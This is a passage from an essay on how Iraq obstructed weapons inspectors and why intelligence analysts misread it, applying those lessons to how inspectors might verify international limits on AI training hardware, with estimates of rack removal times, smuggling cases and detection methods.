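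The inspectors' samples were consistent with Iraq's declarations, but Blix's teams could not close the old gaps in the material balance. UNMOVIC later wrote that a longer stay would have let it follow many issues to a conclusion, but the United States and its allies invaded in March.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

Military and CIA teams began looking for weapons straight after the invasion, with little coordination. According to a CIA account, the US government created the Iraq Survey Group in May 2003 to take over the search. Two former inspectors led it, first David Kay, who had caught the convoy at Falluja, and then Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman.

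The group published its main report in September 2004. *Case Study*, a chapter of the 2005 report by a US presidential commission on intelligence, compared the group's findings with the official American estimate of October 2002 and judged nearly all of the estimate wrong.

| Weapons | American estimate, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade | No attempt to rebuild after 1991; the ability to do so had decayed |
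| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories | No evidence of stocks or mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held up to 500 tons | No substantial stocks and no credible sign of production after 1991 |
| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN limit | Correct |

Iraq had mostly told the truth about its stocks in the late 1990s, after lying about them for years. By 2007, UNMOVIC had also judged that much of the material in Iraq's declarations after 1995 was accurate, with some exceptions. Iraqi scientists admitted only in 2004 that they had destroyed biological agent in 1991 at a site Iraq had never declared, though this lie had protected no weapons.

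Between 2004 and 2011, American troops did find almost 5,000 chemical munitions made in the 1980s. These were scattered remnants of the old programme. Many were corroded, and some injured the soldiers who handled them. The finds also show that neither side could have produced an exact count in the 1990s, because Iraq did not know where all its own shells were.

Iraq had also held on to knowledge. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run its gas-centrifuge project, buried drawings and centrifuge parts in his garden and gave them to the Americans in 2003. The Survey Group concluded that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept the people who could rebuild them, and that Saddam Hussein meant to do so once sanctions ended. The finding about his intentions is less certain than the one about stocks, because searchers in control of the country could establish that factories were idle but had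 to infer his plans largely from what his former subordinates told them.

UNSCOM had spent its last three years searching for a hidden arsenal that, on this evidence, barely existed. Historians and political scientists have offered several explanations for why Iraq nevertheless refused inspectors entry, burned papers and endured sanctions that it might have ended.

### A bluff to deter Iran

After his capture, Saddam Hussein told the FBI that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The archive's editors found this believable. Iraq had relied on chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and its army was much weaker after 1991.

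The record of the 1990s fits this theory poorly. Iraq repeatedly told the Security Council that it had no banned weapons, and spent years trying to prove it. It could have denied having weapons in public while hinting at them in private, but then its leaders would be expected to have discussed the hints. Researchers could look for such discussions in recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his senior officials, which the Americans had captured. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that the political scientist Gregory Koblentz found no evidence to corroborate the theory and ample evidence against it.

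Saddam Hussein's own statement is also weak evidence of a bluff. Deposed and imprisoned, he had good reason to present his ruin as the result of a strategy. A bluff also would not explain the obstruction from 1991 to 1995, when Iraq did have weapons parts and documents to hide. Some officials may have thought Iran's doubts about Iraq's weapons were a useful side effect, but those doubts seem unlikely to have been the reason for the obstruction.

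### Protecting Saddam Hussein

Koblentz argued that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s mainly because it feared for Saddam Hussein's life. Coe and Vaynman set out his evidence. The United States was covertly helping the opposition try to overthrow the regime, and Saddam had survived uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts. The CIA had put people on inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with plotters. On the captured tapes, officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to Saddam's homes or the organisations that guarded him.

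The tapes are the strongest part of this case, because the speakers did not expect foreigners to hear them. The pattern of refusals is weaker evidence than it looks, because from 1996 UNSCOM targeted its searches at the SSO and the Special Republican Guard. Most refusals were therefore bound to happen there, whatever those bodies were hiding.

States with no banned weapons have refused inspections for similar reasons. Coe and Vaynman describe how Britain, which had nothing illegal to hide, opposed inspections in the disarmament talks of the early 1930s. The Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down, and so weaken Britain's promise to defend France.

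Koblentz's argument doesn't explain all of Iraq's concealment. The calutrons and missile parts that Iraq hid in 1991 and 1992 had nothing to do with the president's bodyguards. The air force's list of chemical bombs, which Iraqi officials seized in July 1998, would not have helped anyone find Saddam Hussein, but it did contradict Iraq's earlier declarations.

### The cost of admitting past lies

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers an explanation that fits the air force document better. From 1991 to 2003, Iraq's leaders had to decide how much more to reveal. Each new admission made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, because it showed that earlier declarations had been false, but continued denial also kept sanctions in place.

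The events of 1995 could only have strengthened this fear, because Iraq's largest confession had left it further from sanctions relief. UNMOVIC recalled that after Hussein Kamal's defection, inspectors questioned Iraq's information more and increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had nothing left. An Iraqi official considering another confession in 1998 had good reason to expect more questions and no reward.

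Braut-Hegghammer adds that pervasive "principal-agent problems" made the dilemma worse. In such problems, someone in charge, the principal, has trouble getting subordinates, the agents, to follow orders, or even finding out whether they have. An Iraqi official who had spent years under orders to lie could not be sure that a new order to cooperate was sincere or would last. Anyone who produced a hidden document also had to explain why he still had it, so he would have been safer burning it or keeping it at home.

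According to the Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy the weapons. Many of the officers who kept inspectors out may therefore have believed that there was something to protect. This would also have misled foreign intelligence services, because people in recorded conversations and sincere defectors could have repeated the false belief.

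This explanation accounts well for false and missing papers. It accounts less well for refusals to admit inspectors, because keeping a team out of a barracks hid an earlier lie only if the records were inside. It also assumes that fuller honesty might have ended the sanctions, or that Iraq thought so. But Washington had already said that disarmament alone would not be enough to end them, and in October 1998 President Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to support removing the regime.

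Saddam Hussein may also have thought the Americans already knew that Iraq had disarmed. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, a press report from October 2004, says he believed the CIA was far better at spying than it was. He sent offers of better relations through diplomats and journalists, and a former CIA officer recalled that the Iraqis "really thought they could cut a deal". A leader who believes his opponent knows he is disarmed will treat demands for proof as a pretext and see little point in meeting them.

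Fear for the regime and fear of confessing could easily both have been at work, in different offices and about different things. The evidence suggests that fear for the regime explains most of the refusals from 1996 onwards, and fear of confessing explains much of what Iraq left out of its declarations.

### Why the two sides could not agree on inspections

Coe and Vaynman turn the security problem into a general theory of arms control. They ask why the United States and Iraq did not make a bargain that would have suited both. Iraq would have stayed disarmed and let inspectors confirm it, and the United States would have dropped the sanctions and left the regime alone. They argue that inspections had to be thorough enough to reassure one side without exposing the other to attack, and that in Iraq no level of inspection could do both.

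In the model, state A, the monitor, bargains with state B, which might arm. In each period B can spend $k$ on arming, which succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If B has let inspectors in, they detect an attempt to arm with probability $\tau_o$. The discount factor $\delta < 1$ reduces future gains to their present value.

The *transparency* condition is that B must do better by keeping the deal than by arming in secret:

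$$\delta\left[\lambda+\tau_o(1-\lambda)\right]S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\left[W_n^B-V_p^B\right]-k$$

The right-hand side is what B expects to gain by cheating. $W_n^B$ is what a conflict would be worth to B once it had the new weapons, and $V_p^B$ is what B gets if A punishes it. $S$ is the value the two sides save by avoiding arms and conflict, so it is the largest reward A can offer B for compliance. B loses this reward if it succeeds in arming, which nobody could miss, or if it fails and inspectors detect the attempt. Better inspections raise $\tau_o$, which makes cheating less attractive.

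The *security* condition is that inspections must not reveal so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal:

$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta\left[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

Here $W_o^A$ is what a conflict would be worth to A while B was open to inspection, and it can grow as inspectors learn more. The bracket is what B could expect if it threw the inspectors out and armed openly, where $V_c^B$ is its payoff if that attempt failed and there was no deal. The 1 is the value of the current period, before either side has broken the agreement. The right-hand side is everything the two states have to divide, now and in future. If the payoffs they could expect from breaking the deal add up to more than that, no division can satisfy both.

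The transparency condition therefore sets a minimum level of inspection, $\underline{\tau}$, and the security condition sets a maximum, $\overline{\tau_o}$. A deal is possible only if

$$\underline{\tau} \;\le\; \overline{\tau_o}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that A needs a 70% chance of catching B in each period, but any inspections with more than a 40% chance would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. No schedule of visits could then satisfy both states, even though both would prefer a deal to war.

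Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was such a case. The minimum was high because Iraq had the expertise to rebuild its weapons quickly and had hidden its programmes from American intelligence before. The maximum was low because the inspectors had to visit palaces and question the SSO, which also guarded the president. They contrast this with the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides settled on narrower visits and a sensor at one factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

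The theory explains why an innocent state might refuse inspections, but three of its assumptions fit Iraq badly. One is that, in the basic model, inspectors can miss cheating but never report cheating that did not happen. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that more frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain. False alarms were Iraq's main problem after 1995, when truck movements and missing papers led UNSCOM to suspect weapons that did not exist.

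The model also considers only whether a state is arming now. UNSCOM was also trying to find out what Iraq had done with weapons it made in the 1980s, and more visits could not recreate records that Iraq had not kept. Coe and Vaynman point to the Survey Group as proof that inspections of Iraq could have been thorough enough to settle the matter, but the group worked under a military occupation, with Saddam Hussein's officials in custody.

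Finally, they treat American efforts to overthrow the regime as largely a way to end its weapons programmes. If Washington also wanted Saddam Hussein gone for other reasons, even perfect inspections might not have protected him. The 2003 invasion is some evidence for that, because it came while Iraq was letting inspectors in.

### How intelligence analysts misread the obstruction

American analysts mostly took obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. But as with the refusal at the Ministry of Agriculture in 1992, a state with nothing to hide might have behaved in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst begins at even odds. A state that is hiding weapons obstructs inspectors with probability 0.9, and an innocent one with probability 0.1. After seeing obstruction, the analyst should believe that the state is hiding weapons with probability

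$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=90\%$$

But if an innocent state fears that inspectors will help its enemies, it might obstruct with probability 0.6, and the same calculation then gives only 60%. An analyst who thinks an innocent state is equally likely to have this fear or not should use the average of 0.1 and 0.6, which is 0.35, giving 72%.

Counting repeated refusals as separate evidence makes the mistake worse. An analyst who assumed that innocent states rarely obstruct, and counted five refusals this way, would reach odds of 59,049 to 1 against innocence. But a frightened state's refusals would mostly have the same cause, so the later ones would add little evidence.

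Iraq's cooperation should have made analysts less confident that it was hiding weapons. On the same figures, a state that is hiding weapons lets inspectors in with probability 0.1, and a frightened innocent one does so with probability 0.4. An analyst who had put the chance that Iraq was hiding weapons at 60% should have lowered it to about 27% in late 2002, when Iraq let inspectors in. The drop should have been smaller in practice, because the threat of invasion would have made any state more willing to cooperate, but the estimate should still have fallen.

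The presidential commission found that analysts had moved the burden of proof on to Iraq. Their starting hypothesis, that a government with this history was probably still hiding weapons, was reasonable, but over time it "hardened into a presumption". In October 1997 the American agencies' joint nuclear committee still had "no firm evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Five years later most of the agencies judged that Iraq was doing so, relying heavily on its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes.

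The tubes could have been used in centrifuges for enriching uranium, but they had exactly the same dimensions and material as tubes for ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, most analysts called this a cover story. Specialists at the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, according to the National Security Archive, and the Survey Group later concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

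Analysts who count both an admission and a denial as signs of guilt have made an error in probability. If $H$ is the hypothesis that Iraq is hiding weapons, and $E$ is any observation, then

$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E)$$

The prior belief is a weighted average of the two possible beliefs afterwards, so if seeing $E$ would raise it, not seeing $E$ must lower it.

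The CIA reached similar conclusions about its own work in *Misreading Intentions*, a review dated 5 January 2006. beSpacific's *National Security Archive FOIA Request Surfaces WMD Document* quotes its finding that analysts had neglected to look at Iraq's deceptions "through an Iraqi prism". According to passages quoted by Time magazine, *Misreading Intentions* judged that the inspections of 1991 made the Iraqi leadership panic and secretly destroy much of what it had not declared, along with the evidence. It also judged that Kamal's defection in 1995 persuaded Iraq that it could not keep large programmes while under sanctions, and that Iraq then adopted a policy of disclosure. The CIA mistook "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" for more of the old deception, because analysts give great weight to the knowledge that a party is good at deceiving.

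The review may have made the change of policy sound tidier than it was. Iraqi officials were still burning papers in front of inspectors in 1997 and seizing documents in 1998, so an analyst at the time had some reason to doubt that the policy had changed. The review also describes how Saddam Hussein underestimated both the inspectors and the response that deceiving them would bring, a point Pincus (2012) highlighted in an article about it.

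The agencies had also made the opposite mistake. In November 1990 they expected Iraq to need until the late 1990s to build a bomb, but after the war they found it had been much closer. The commission thought this humbling discovery influenced their estimates for years. They then accepted bad sources that fitted their expectations. Nearly all their information on mobile biological factories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

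How far these errors caused the war is disputed. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgments. But a British government memo of July 2002, published by the National Security Archive, records the head of British foreign intelligence reporting from Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Both accounts could be true, since politicians can choose which doubts to pass on without asking analysts to change their conclusions.

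### What the inspectors concluded

In 2005 UNMOVIC began compiling a history of Iraq's weapons and the efforts to find them. Much of the full text could help someone build such weapons, so UNMOVIC first published the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). UNMOVIC's view was that monitoring had worked while inspectors were in the country, and the Survey Group's findings largely support this.

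They were less satisfied with the task the Security Council had set. They wrote that asking a state to prove it has nothing left is "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". South Africa and Libya had satisfied inspectors without such a struggle, but both had admitted their past programmes and invited the inspectors in. Their cases are therefore better evidence of the value of volunteering than of how to treat a state that refuses to.

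The secret destruction of 1991 had made it almost impossible for Iraq to prove what it had destroyed. At al-Azzizziyah, Iraq supplied substantial documents about its biological bombs and dug up the remains, but inspectors could confirm only that it had destroyed such bombs there, not exactly how many. UNMOVIC thought the remaining doubt was perhaps very small. It suggested that Resolution 687 might have prevented the problem by specifying penalties for breaking its rules on destruction. That seems optimistic, because Iraq was already risking war when it destroyed the weapons in secret.

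Inspectors had destroyed evidence too. In September 1991 Iraq presented many empty bombs at Muthanna, and the inspectors counted them by type and had them destroyed without noting their markings. Some later turned out to have been made for biological agents, and UNSCOM had to ask Iraq for its video recordings to work out how many. UNMOVIC's compendium advises inspectors to record every identifying mark before destroying weapons, and to put weapons into sealed storage when there is no urgent need to destroy them. Any equipment that inspectors did destroy had to be beyond repair, because Iraq had repaired a mixing bowl and two casting chambers by welding metal into the notches that inspectors had cut.

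Keeping samples was also worthwhile. When inspections began, laboratories could not reliably test biological samples that contained disinfectant. Years later, when methods had improved, some of those samples tested positive for the anthrax strain Iraq had used. UNMOVIC recommended keeping samples for 15 years, because a later test can expose a clean-up that defeated earlier ones.

The compilers doubted that any inspection, however fast, could stop a state from hiding or destroying its paperwork. They had more confidence in records held abroad. Between the mid-1970s and 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers sold Iraq important equipment and materials for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 branches of foreign banks handled the payments. Each purchase left contracts, shipping papers and letters of credit in other countries, where Iraq could not reach them. Searches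 of Iraqi computers were less productive. Specialists copied files, searched them for key words and found some useful information about missile purchases, but UNMOVIC had too few translators for the work.

Inspectors had needed several methods to uncover what Iraq was hiding. They exposed Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX by combining suppliers' records, documents, interviews, defectors' accounts and chemical traces. Iraq might have explained away any one of these on its own.

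UNMOVIC also thought that an inspectorate must be independent and be seen as independent. After UNSCOM had been used for eavesdropping, UNMOVIC hired its own staff, bought commercial satellite pictures and accepted intelligence from governments without giving any back. It conceded that it probably received less information as a result, since intelligence services usually expect something in return. The loss may have been modest, because UNMOVIC found that tips from governments were often out of date when they arrived and that its own visits produced more timely and accurate information.

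## Inspecting AI hardware that can be moved

An AI cluster is a set of AI chips mounted in racks and linked by fast networks so that they can train or run a large model together. Like Iraq's calutrons, it is specialised, uses a great deal of electricity and can be moved by lorry. If governments agreed to limit AI training, their inspectors would have to look for undeclared clusters and for chips diverted from declared sites or approved buyers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate this search from checking what declared data centres compute, which depends largely on digital records.

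No international agreement in force in December 2026 gives inspectors the right to make such a search. The nearest existing practice is a government's check on its own exports. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and its Commerce Department sometimes visits foreign buyers to see whether the goods are where they should be. These visits cover particular shipments and don't entitle anyone to search the rest of the country.

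### What the proposals would let inspectors do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. The treaty would ban any training run of more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times as many. To enforce the ban, the treaty would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility.

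Each country would have 120 days to register these clusters, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and would update the register every 90 days. Before moving any chips, a country would give 14 days' notice, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the move. At declared sites, inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras and measure electricity, heat and network traffic.

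Several of the rules would have been useful in Iraq. They would bar countries from rotating small stocks of chips among sites to defeat monitoring, and from destroying chips unsupervised. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. A certificate for each item would have spared UNSCOM much of its trouble with Iraq's secret destruction of July 1991.

The 120 days are a weakness, since Iraq needed only about six weeks in 1991 to bury its magnets and clear its laboratories. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by proposing that intelligence agencies find the big data centres before the treaty takes effect, and that inspectors go to the largest ones on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips.

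For undeclared sites, the draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials from another country could watch it and inspect people and vehicles as they left. This would be better than what Kay's team had at Abu Ghraib, where Iraq kept the inspectors out for days while crews moved the equipment. But the officials would have to be at the exits when the country learned which site had been chosen, and the draft makes that difficult. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of itself, and even if it didn't, it would learn the target during the discussion.

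The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, whereas UNMOVIC averaged more than six inspections a day in Iraq. Foreign inspectors might get less physical access to military and intelligence data centres, which would make the treaty easier to sign. But such exemptions can cover the places that matter most, as the rules for Iraq's sensitive sites did.

Other proposals are more modest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech system that could start soon. Governments would declare their data centres, and inspectors would count the chips, check a random sample against a register and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen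 racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

Researchers disagree about how much satellites can contribute. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods because the images are less robust. Scher and Thiergart thought that looking for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that a government could probably hide smaller ones among ordinary computers. A year later, Scher and colleagues thought that intelligence services could probably find sites with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s. Both numbers are judgments, and nobody has tested them against a government that was trying to hide its data centres. Iraq's experience suggests caution, since one centrifuge factory survived the 1991 bombing intact only because nobody outside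 the country knew what it was for.

### Racks and calutrons

By Nvidia's figures, its GB200 NVL72, a common rack in large AI clusters, holds 72 chips and weighs about 1.36 tonnes. A cluster of 100,000 chips would therefore need

$$\frac{100{,}000}{72}\approx 1{,}390\ \text{racks}, \qquad 1{,}390\times 1.36\approx 1{,}890\ \text{tonnes}$$

That would fill about 95 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each, or 100 if crews load only whole racks, 14 to a lorry. The convoy that left Falluja in June 1991 had more than 85 vehicles.

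The cluster weighs about as much as 47 of Iraq's magnets, but it would be much easier to move. A 40-ton magnet needs a crane and a tank transporter. A rack is about the size of a tall refrigerator, and a few people can roll it onto an ordinary lorry with a tail lift. Many small crews can also work on the 1,390 racks at the same time, whereas adding people to a crew does not make lifting a magnet faster.

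Disconnecting the cabling and cooling would slow a crew down somewhat. The thousands of copper cables that link the chips inside a rack travel with it, but the crew has to disconnect the optical fibres between racks, the power supply and the liquid coolant pipes. A crew in a hurry could skip labelling the connections, cut the fibres and replace them later.

A rack keeps most of its value if the crew handles it gently, so a government would have good reason to save the hardware. At the price that Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 H100s would cost more than $3 billion. Iraq buried its magnets and dug them up again, but racks would not survive that treatment. They need dry storage, and they cannot compute anything until they are in another building with enough electricity and cooling. A country can therefore hide its chips from inspectors by keeping them on the road, but it cannot train a model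 on them during that time.

Twitter's move out of a data centre in Sacramento gives some idea of how fast people can remove racks. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk*, managers had told Musk, who had recently bought the company, that the move would take at least six months. At Christmas 2022 he sent in a small improvised crew, which moved more than 700 racks, each weighing about 1.1 tonnes, in three days. Twitter's service was unstable for some time afterwards, and Musk later called the move a mistake.

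At that speed, 1,390 racks would take six days. A government could probably do it faster with soldiers, spare lorries and a rehearsed plan. If crews at each of ten loading bays filled a lorry with 14 racks every hour, they could empty the building in about ten hours. Draining the coolant carefully would add time. Clearing a large cluster would therefore probably take between half a day and a week. An inspection with fourteen days' notice would be useless, and a 24-hour delay might be too long without guards at the exits.

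The inspected country wouldn't need to move the whole cluster either. At Twitter's pace, a crew could remove about 230 racks in 24 hours, or a sixth of the cluster. Each chip in these racks counts as about two and a half H100s by the draft treaty's measure, so the removed racks would equal about 42,000 H100s. Once reinstalled, the chips could reach the treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations in about seven hours.

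The next table applies the same arithmetic to clusters of different sizes. The times, and the ratings of satellites and power monitoring, come from Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips run at half their top speed.

| Computing power, in H100s | Racks of 72 newer chips | Lorries | Time to reach the limit | Usefulness of satellites | Usefulness of power monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
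| 100,000 | About 560 | 40 | Under 3 hours | High | High |
| 10,000 | About 56 | 4 | 28 hours | High | High |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 | 12 days | Some | None |
| 100 | Part of one | 1 | 117 days | None | None |

A convoy of 40 lorries would be conspicuous, as the Iraqi one was. The third row gives a harder case, in which a single lorry could carry enough racks to break the treaty in under two weeks. Satellites and electricity meters would not help much to find the lorry's destination.

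### What a convoy would leave behind

A large AI cluster would leave traces much like the wiring, plumbing and power supply at Tarmiya. Each rack in the example uses about 120 kilowatts, so the 1,390 racks would draw about 167 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Nobody could remove the site's power and cooling equipment in a night, because it would include a substation, heavy transmission lines, pumps, pipes and large cooling units. Scher and colleagues point out that even publicly available satellite pictures show the transmission lines that feed aluminium smelters and other big consumers. A government could bury its lines, but the digging would take a long time and would be visible from space. The buildings also give off enough waste heat for thermal cameras to detect.

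The electricity company's records would be useful too, especially if the company sold power across a border or had foreign shareholders who held copies. They could show when the site began to use power and when consumption suddenly fell. If it dropped from 167 megawatts to almost nothing on the evening before an inspection, the inspectors would know roughly when someone had shut down a lot of equipment. The photographs of al-Alam gave UNSCOM similar information, and a precise date helps inspectors ask better questions.

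But these traces show capacity, not what the equipment was doing. A cloud-computing company or a cryptocurrency miner might use as much electricity as an AI cluster and need similar cooling. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre, so they evidently expect many false leads.

Electricity records are also poor evidence that a banned training run took place. An H100 uses 700 watts. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a run of $10^{24}$ operations on H100s would take about 281,000 chip-hours and use

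$$281{,}000\ \text{hours}\times 0.7\ \text{kW}\approx 197\ \text{MWh}$$

The 167-megawatt site would use that much electricity in little more than an hour. An illegal run could easily disappear into its ordinary consumption.

Small clusters leave fewer traces. A hundred H100s draw 70 kilowatts, which a university, factory or office block could supply without building anything. Scher and colleagues compare each chip's power use to that of an average American home, so the electricity company would see demand rise by about as much as if 100 homes had been added.

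### Loose chips

A government could also hide some computing power from inspectors by taking the chips out of their racks. The version of the H100 that fits into an ordinary server is a card weighing between one and two kilograms. Sixteen of these cards, the most that a private owner could keep unmonitored under the draft treaty, would fit in the boot of a car. If each card weighed two kilograms with its packaging, 1,000 of them would weigh two tonnes, and two vans could carry them.

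Smugglers already trade in chips like these. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 processors between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. At about $31,000 a chip, $160 million would buy some 5,000 processors, which would fill about half a lorry if they were all cards.

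Iraq had few things as valuable for their size as AI chips. The missile gyroscopes it smuggled in 1995 came closest, and UNSCOM's factory cameras did not record them. A camera in a data centre has the same limitation, since it can show that a chip has left a rack but not that 1,000 others have arrived in a warehouse across town.

Loose chips are less useful than a cluster. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit, but 100 such sets working together without loss of speed would need only about a week. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for this with the usual training methods, but researchers are finding ways to train models across distant sites. Scher and Thiergart see this as one of the main threats to verification, because many small data centres could act as one large one. The draft treaty would ban research into such methods and treat chips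 that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. Inspectors would still have to find the chips and show that they were connected.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 show how people get round existing controls. The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send its servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker.

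The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and presented itself as their final user. A shipping firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

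The manufacturer's own compliance staff wanted to see the servers. According to the indictment, the defendants filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of dummies, physical copies that did not work, and set some up in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Some of the same dummies were later displayed for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen the labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them onto the dummies and their boxes. They then repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse filmed them.

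Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that he admitted four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Much of the story is therefore still alleged, though Sun's plea makes the main outline more credible.

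The dummies resemble the debris of ordinary warheads that Iraq scattered at its destruction sites in 1992, which misled UNSCOM for nearly six years. In both cases, someone supplied what they knew inspectors would count. Visitors who expected boxed servers in a warehouse and had a list of serial numbers could have been satisfied. Idle servers would not have looked odd, because new equipment can sit in boxes for innocent reasons. The Justice Department calls the second display an attempt and does not say what the Commerce Department's inspectors concluded.

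A more ordinary trick is to lie on paper about who is buying. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* describes another case, in which prosecutors in Georgia charged three people with trying to buy restricted chips for China through Thailand. The Daily Signal reports that they ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, and named Thai companies as the buyers. The purchases had apparently fallen through by February 2024. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four more people over exports of Nvidia processors. In early October 2026, according to Constantin, prosecutors also charged a Californian with sending AI servers worth $300 million to China.

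Some of those accused of smuggling AI servers worked in the supply chain. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over forged documents for exports of AI servers to China. They included a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

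These are all cases of private smuggling, in which the accused had to hide from the governments of the countries they worked in. A government that broke a treaty would have far more resources for hiding hardware, since it could supply the warehouse, the customs papers and the guards itself.

### Slowing a removal or making it visible

When the other side can clear a site quickly, inspectors can either slow the clearing down or make sure that it leaves evidence.

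Guards at the exits would do most to prevent removal. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors stayed outside certain factories for up to 13 years and could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them. A similar team outside a data centre would check every vehicle big enough to carry a rack, and would not need to see any computer. Because the team would already be there, the site would have no warning time. The team could not realistically search every briefcase, so loose chips might still get out a few at a time.

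Seals and cameras inside the building would help inspectors detect the removal of chips. If inspectors seal each rack to the floor and each server into its rack, a crew would have to break hundreds of seals to remove the chips. The broken seals would show that something had been taken, but not where it went. Iraq moved tagged equipment in 1995, and the tags allowed inspectors to notice. Scher and Thiergart also discuss tamper-proof enclosures that would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open them. They estimate that these would take one or two years to develop, and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

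Concentrating the chips in fewer buildings would leave inspectors with fewer exits to watch. Scher and colleagues would also require every cluster to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. Twelve hours is quick for a distant site but much too slow for a surprise inspection, so their plan depends on inspectors living near the largest clusters. Resident inspectors can still miss hidden work, as UNSCOM's missile monitors did.

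Random checks can catch large removals cheaply. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the racks in a hall are dummies, and that the inspectors' test exposes a dummy with probability $s$. If they test $n$ racks at random, the chance of exposing at least one is about

$$1-(1-fs)^n$$

If 5% of the racks are dummies and the test always detects a dummy, checking 45 racks gives a 90% chance of finding one. But if inspectors only read labels, which can be loosened with a hair dryer and moved, $s$ is close to zero and a bigger sample barely helps. Inspectors have to switch the machines on. Scher and Thiergart note that some chips, including the H100, already contain a secret digital key. Inspectors could send such a chip a random number, check its signed reply against the register, and then time the chip on a standard calculation.

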